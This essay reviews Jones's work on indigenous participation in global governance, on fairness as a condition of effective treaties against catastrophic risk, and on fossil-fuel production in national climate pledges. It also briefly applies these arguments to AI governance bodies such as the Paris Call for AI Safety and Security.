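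The seal ban illustrates why information matters. Inuit hunters could have told European lawmakers that buyers would not distinguish pup skins from other sealskins. Legitimacy matters because governments and the public are more likely to comply with a policy they regard as fairly made, and a plan against a global catastrophe may need compliance almost everywhere. Sharing burdens fairly is partly a matter of justice, but it is also convenient for negotiators to place burdens on people who are absent.

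These reasons are in some tension with the book, in which Jones criticises officials for treating indigenous participation as a means to their own ends. Information and legitimacy are reasons of that kind too, because they make inclusion depend on its results. If experts already had all the information they needed, or if consultation delayed an urgent response, the same reasoning could justify leaving people out. A legal right would be harder to outweigh. But the practical reasons apply even to people who have no such right, and they are most of the people a global catastrophe would affect.

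The legal right that Jones defends belongs to peoples and does not by itself extend to the public at large or to people not yet born. Her book discusses another possible basis for the public to take part. The legal scholar Nahuel Maisley has argued that the human right to take part in public affairs includes a right to take part in international law-making through NGOs. Jones considers such a right valuable and legally justifiable, but insufficient for indigenous peoples. Future generations cannot use either right. At most, an indigenous people that takes part today may defend the interests of its own descendants, because the people continues to exist after its present members die. Everyone else's descendants still depend on institutions like those in Jones's 2018 paper.

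### Who takes part in governing AI

The question of who takes part can also be asked about the governance of AI, although this application is not Jones's own and her book does not cover any AI body. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI, who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other stakeholders. Every UN member state can join the dialogue. An indigenous people would probably have to attend as a stakeholder alongside companies and charities, which is the treatment that Jones finds inadequate. It might have good reason to attend, for example because developers could use recordings in its language as training data, and states could agree on rules that permitted or prevented this.

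Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make binding rules. The commitments that companies accept come from smaller groups. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

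On Jones's first criterion, the Paris Call does fairly well in one respect, because companies that build AI systems know things about them that governments do not. But Google, Meta and the Chinese developers hold much of the relevant knowledge, and people harmed by an AI system may notice failures that its developer has missed. The Call's legitimacy is weaker, since more than 180 UN member states did not sign. The burdens are also uneven, because an accident with a powerful system could harm people in countries that had no part in deciding how carefully to test it.

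Getting more governments to sign would help with all three problems, but it would not give indigenous peoples a voice of their own. Under Jones's proposed right, a people could demand a hearing at the UN. The right would not help them much against the companies, because it places duties on states and international organisations, not on the developer whose system affects them.

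## Fairness as a condition of effective treaties, 2021 to 2026

Jones's third body of work is about fairness. In *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (2023), a chapter in the introductory volume *The Era of Global Risk*, Jones argues that policies against catastrophic risk will work better if they consider global justice, in particular who causes harm, who suffers it and who bears the cost of preventing it. She also thinks governments can design policies that reduce a risk and an injustice together.

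### Individuals, systems and justice

The chapter's title refers to Martin Rees's warning in *Our Final Century* that individuals or small groups with advanced technology could cause a global catastrophe through error or terror. A virus that researchers had altered to study pandemics might leak from a laboratory, or a cult like Japan's Aum Shinrikyo might release one on purpose. If individuals are the danger, the obvious remedy is to watch and restrain them, and Rees considered, with distaste, whether only a police state could control the most dangerous technologies.

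Jones accepts that these dangers are real and that technical work on them will remain necessary. But she follows later researchers who looked beyond individuals. Liu, Lauta and Maas, for instance, distinguished a hazard from a society's vulnerability and exposure to it. Kuhlemann drew attention to slow damage from ordinary economic growth, which no malicious or careless individual causes. Jones objects that even researchers who study systems rarely ask who gains from them. They tend to treat climate change as a failure of coordination among everyone who burns fuel, which hides large differences in responsibility.

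Jones is not quite fair to one of the papers she criticises. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, call a risk "latent" if many people cause damage without knowing it, and a "commons" risk if they know and carry on anyway. Jones first reports both categories accurately, using fossil fuels before and after the discovery of global warming as her example. Later in the chapter, she writes only that they class climate change as a latent risk. They think it could be latent today if the climate proves more sensitive than expected, but also that failure to act together may make it a commons risk.

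Her criticism is still valid despite the slip, since neither category takes account of who emitted what. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues could reply that they sort risks by how to prevent them, not by who is to blame. One remedy they mention for commons risks is a stronger political voice for future generations, citing Jones's 2018 paper.

The underlying disagreement is over whether catastrophes can be prevented without assigning blame. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, describes the philosopher Toby Ord as wary of assigning blame and of letting the protection of humanity's future become a partisan cause. Ord's worry is practical, because blame can break up a coalition. Jones thinks the question of blame will come up anyway, since the countries that suffer most will raise it as soon as negotiations begin.

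McLaughlin finds that philosophers of climate justice have neglected catastrophe in turn. They usually assume a limit on warming and debate how to share the cost of staying below it. Any defensible limit rules out mass death, so they have little reason to discuss it. But governments are not staying within such limits, and McLaughlin asks what follows when states fail in their duties. He thinks the danger of catastrophe matters most for judging how far protesters may go in resisting climate injustice. Jones instead treats justice as a way to make agreements succeed in the first place.

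Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had linked injustice to risk before the chapter appeared. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues told a House of Lords committee in January 2021 that global injustice worsens hazards such as climate change and makes societies more vulnerable to them. Jones was not among the five authors, although they too cite her 2018 paper. They assert the link more than they demonstrate it. CSER's research programme on the subject gives the historical example of the European colonisation of the Americas, which may have wiped out more than 80% of the indigenous population and so was, for those peoples, a catastrophe on the scale that risk researchers study.

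### Who caused climate change

Jones's own example is climate change. According to figures Jones collects, the United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, and the European Union and the United Kingdom another 22%. China produced 12.7%, while India, Africa and South America produced around 3% each. Yet the countries most exposed to climate disasters are mainly poorer ones.

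Emissions are divided more unequally by income. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest 10% of the world's people caused 52% of emissions, and the poorest half caused 7%. On average, a person in the richest 10% therefore caused about 37 times as much as a person in the poorest half.

Responsibility for emissions falls on somewhat different groups in the two sets of figures. North Americans and EU citizens account for only about half of the richest tenth's emissions, and citizens of China and India for about a fifth. A treaty that assigns duties to states can miss wealthy people in poorer countries and burden poor people in rich ones, unless governments also share the costs fairly among their own people.

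Climate policy can create injustices of its own. Incentives for ethanol fuel diverted crops from food and raised food prices for poor households. Hydroelectric reservoirs have forced people in many countries from their homes. A government that closes a coal mine may ruin the surrounding town if nobody retrains the workers or cleans up the site. Jones sees these harms as reasons to design climate policy better rather than delay it.

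### From binding targets to voluntary pledges

The 1992 UN climate convention adopted the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states must act but developed states must take the lead. An annex listed the industrial countries, including former Soviet states. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding numerical limits on emissions for the listed countries only. This division came to look outdated, at least to richer countries, as emissions grew in China, Brazil and South Africa.

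The Paris Agreement of 2015 ended the strict division. Every country must submit a pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, but decides for itself what to promise. Some differences remain, particularly over finance, and many poorer countries make part of their pledge conditional on help from richer ones.

Jones draws a lesson for other catastrophic risks from climate negotiations. She writes that many governments, most prominently the US government, treated equity as an unnecessary barrier. They wanted all countries to cut emissions but did not offer poorer ones money or technology. Poorer countries refused, and thirty years of disagreement followed.

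Her account leaves out the support that the Kyoto Protocol lost because of its version of equity, which applied differentiated responsibilities more strictly than any climate treaty since. In July 1997, five months before governments adopted the protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any agreement that limited developed countries' emissions without also setting new commitments for developing countries in the same period. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate for approval, so the United States, then the largest emitter, stayed out of the treaty.

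Jones could answer that the vote supports her, because it shows a rich country refusing to take the lead. But the senators also argued that it was unfair for American industry to carry costs its competitors escaped. The emissions record gives good grounds to reject that claim, yet the treaty still needed the votes of people who believed it. The deadlock was caused partly by rich countries' neglect of equity and partly by disagreement about what equity required. Governments would also have found it hard to give up cheap fossil fuels even if they had agreed on who owed what.

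Universal pledges also did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement. The country gave notice of withdrawal on 27 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later.

### Ozone and nuclear weapons

Jones does not compare the climate treaties with agreements on other dangers, but two comparisons help to test her claim.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, supports Jones's argument. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members agreed to create a fund for their additional costs. China and India, which had held back until then, joined within two years. Every UN member state now belongs. Zaelke (2026) writes enthusiastically about the results in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*.

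The fund probably mattered a great deal to China and India, but the protocol had other advantages. Few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were affordable, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. Fossil fuels are far harder to replace, and a comparable fund for them would have to be much larger.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is evidence against Jones's argument about fairness, because it is unfair but has restrained a catastrophic danger for more than half a century. It lets only five members keep nuclear weapons, yet nearly every state has joined, and few have built a bomb since 1970. Most members still gain from the treaty because their neighbours have also promised not to build nuclear weapons. The inequality has caused problems, however, as resentment over slow disarmament contributed to the separate 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

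A treaty can therefore succeed without being fair. Fairness matters most when a treaty needs sacrifices from countries that did little to cause the problem and would gain little by joining early. The climate treaties fit that description better than the nuclear one.

### Debt, patents and investor claims

Some economic rules would obstruct even a fair climate treaty. Jones discusses three sets of these rules and the reforms researchers have proposed for each.

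Investment treaties often allow a foreign company to take a government to arbitration over a measure that damages the company's investment. Companies have used arbitration to challenge environmental rules and refusals to permit fossil fuel projects. A poor country may abandon or delay a climate measure because it cannot afford to defend a case, even one it might win. States could amend these treaties or withdraw from them strategically.

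Debt reduces what governments can spend. By 2018 developing countries were spending an average of more than 10% of their revenue on repayments, and some as much as 70%. Disasters then force them to borrow more. Vanuatu's government debt rose from 21% to 39% of GDP as it paid for reconstruction after Cyclone Pam in 2015. Proposals include cancelling debts, exchanging them for spending on climate action, and making more use of the reserve assets that the International Monetary Fund issues.

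Jones writes that developing countries' debt to the IMF, the World Bank and other governments rose from about 30% of GDP in 1960 to 170% in 2019, a total of more than $8 trillion. This cannot be right as presented. If $8 trillion were 170% of these countries' GDP, their combined GDP would be about $4.7 trillion, and China's alone was several times that. She has probably combined two measures. The 170% looks like total debt, including what companies, households and governments owe to lenders at home, and the $8 trillion looks like debt to foreign lenders of all kinds. Official lenders hold only part of either, so the 170% overstates what these countries owe them. Her argument still holds because it depends on the burden of repayment.

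Patents are the remaining obstacle. Five rich countries accounted for 75% of the low-carbon inventions patented between 2005 and 2015, and one study that Jones cites found that intellectual property rights reduced imports of solar technology into countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Countries with a large historical responsibility for warming can thus profit by selling low-carbon technology to the countries that warming harms. Jones reports proposals to waive these rights, as campaigners sought to do for Covid-19 vaccines. The case for a waiver on solar panels has weakened, because prices have fallen so far that the cost of borrowing to install them is probably the greater barrier. The case may be stronger for newer technologies.

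### What national pledges omit

Arbitration claims are a particular threat to governments that want to stop extracting oil, gas or coal. The Paris Agreement does not address fossil fuel production, a gap Jones had worked on at CSER. In *Tapping the potential of NDCs and LT-LEDS to address fossil fuel production*, Jones, Muñoz Cabré and colleagues (2021) examined how many countries had addressed fossil fuel production in their own pledges. They searched 38 new or updated pledges and 11 long-term climate strategies for terms such as "coal", "extract" and "just transition", then read every document in full to catch what the search had missed.

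Of the 38 pledges, 23 mentioned fossil fuel production, while about a third of the producing countries did not mention it. A few governments had begun planning to end production. Denmark set an end date of 2050 for North Sea extraction, and France set one of 2040. Others planned to start or increase production. Argentina wanted more natural gas as a "transition fuel", and Senegal expected to start producing oil and gas in 2022. Kenya raised fairness directly by linking international support to leaving its oil and coal in the ground.

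Whether plans for more extraction became more common depends on how one counts them. Jones and colleagues report in one passage that 15 countries foresaw continued or expanded production, and in another that 7 mentioned it explicitly. The larger number seems to include countries that promised cleaner extraction without limiting the amount. If only explicit mentions count, the share of pledges with such plans fell from 22% in the first round to 16% in the second.

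A later update, *Connecting the dots* (Jones, Verkuijl and colleagues, 2023), found the opposite trend. It mapped the references again for the UN's first review of progress under the Paris Agreement. In an article for the website Carbon Brief, *Nearly half of recent climate pledges plan to keep extracting fossil fuels*, Jones gives the shares as a third of first-round pledges and 46% of second-round ones. The update used the broader definition, and by then more countries had submitted pledges. The broader definition is defensible, because making an oil well cleaner does not stop it from producing oil. However, the 46% is not comparable with the earlier 16%, since the two figures measure different things.

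At the COP28 climate conference at the end of 2023, governments agreed to transition away from fossil fuels. IISD's *How the Transition Away From Fossil Fuel Production Can Be Included*, published in 2024, suggested ways to write that promise into the pledges due in 2025. Few countries seem to have done so. The e-mc2.gr opinion article *Countries must confront fossil fuels head-on in their NDCs* names Colombia and Vanuatu as rare exceptions. The main decision of COP30 in November 2025 did not mention fossil fuels.

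The law has advanced further than states' climate pledges. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that the content of their pledges matters. It also said that a state may commit an internationally wrongful act if it fails to take appropriate action on emissions, including by producing fossil fuels, licensing exploration or granting subsidies. According to e-mc2.gr, a government may therefore break the law if it submits a pledge that ignores fossil fuels while approving new drilling. That reading is plausible, but the court did not rule on any particular country's pledge, and its opinion is not binding. The opinion still gives campaigners a legal argument about fossil fuel production that the text of the Paris Agreement does not provide.

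### Do treaties work?

Jones makes a broader claim about effectiveness in her book on indigenous peoples. Nicholson quotes her remark that "only trade and investment treaties have consistently achieved their intended objectives". Her likely source is a synthesis that Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2022.

In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman describes how the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. The team then converted the results to a common scale and pooled the 82 higher-quality studies.

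Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable benefit overall. The studies even associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with less. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

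If this synthesis was her source, Jones changed its category from "trade and finance" to "trade and investment". The difference matters because the synthesis covered only treaties among more than two countries, and most investment treaties are bilateral. It therefore provides little evidence on whether the agreements she criticises for obstructing climate policy achieve their own aims.

The treaties that worked best in the study by Hoffman's team come from the economic system Jones considers unjust. This is a difficulty for her argument, although the team did not test fairness. Poirier and Hoffman also report signs that treaties have less effect when more countries negotiate them, perhaps because each compromise weakens the text, so the wider participation Jones favours may make treaties less effective. Unlike climate treaties, however, trade treaties give members access to each other's markets,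 which they can lose if they cheat, so even countries that think the terms unfair have a reason to comply.

The synthesis is weaker evidence against environmental treaties than its headline suggests. Researchers have studied many of these treaties too little to detect a benefit, and because states choose which treaties to join, it is hard to know how they would have behaved without them. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, reviewed 147 articles and concluded that success also depends on implementation and on credible, accountable leadership. The Montreal Protocol combined its fund with trade restrictions, so it is impossible to tell from its record how much either would have achieved alone.

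### AI, biology and nuclear weapons

Jones ends by calling for similar research on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons and volcanoes. She wants to know which economic forces drive dangerous technologies, who would bear the harm, and who gains or loses from policies to prevent it. She sees a chance to "get international politics right from the start" where governments have barely begun to negotiate.

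The governance of biological risk already resembles her climate case. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed one of the hardest decisions, what countries should receive in return for sharing samples of dangerous viruses. Poorer countries had seen richer ones buy up most of the early Covid-19 vaccines and did not want to hand over samples without a promise of access to vaccines. They could insist on fairness because vaccine makers needed their samples.

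Developing countries had similar leverage in the ozone and climate negotiations, because their future emissions could undo everyone else's cuts. States without nuclear weapons can threaten to build them. Most countries have no comparable leverage over advanced AI, since a few companies in a few countries develop the strongest systems and could continue without anyone else's agreement. Jones's practical argument, that unfair terms lead to deadlock, is therefore weaker for AI than for the climate. A country that has no AI industry but might suffer from an AI accident would have to rely mainly on the moral argument.
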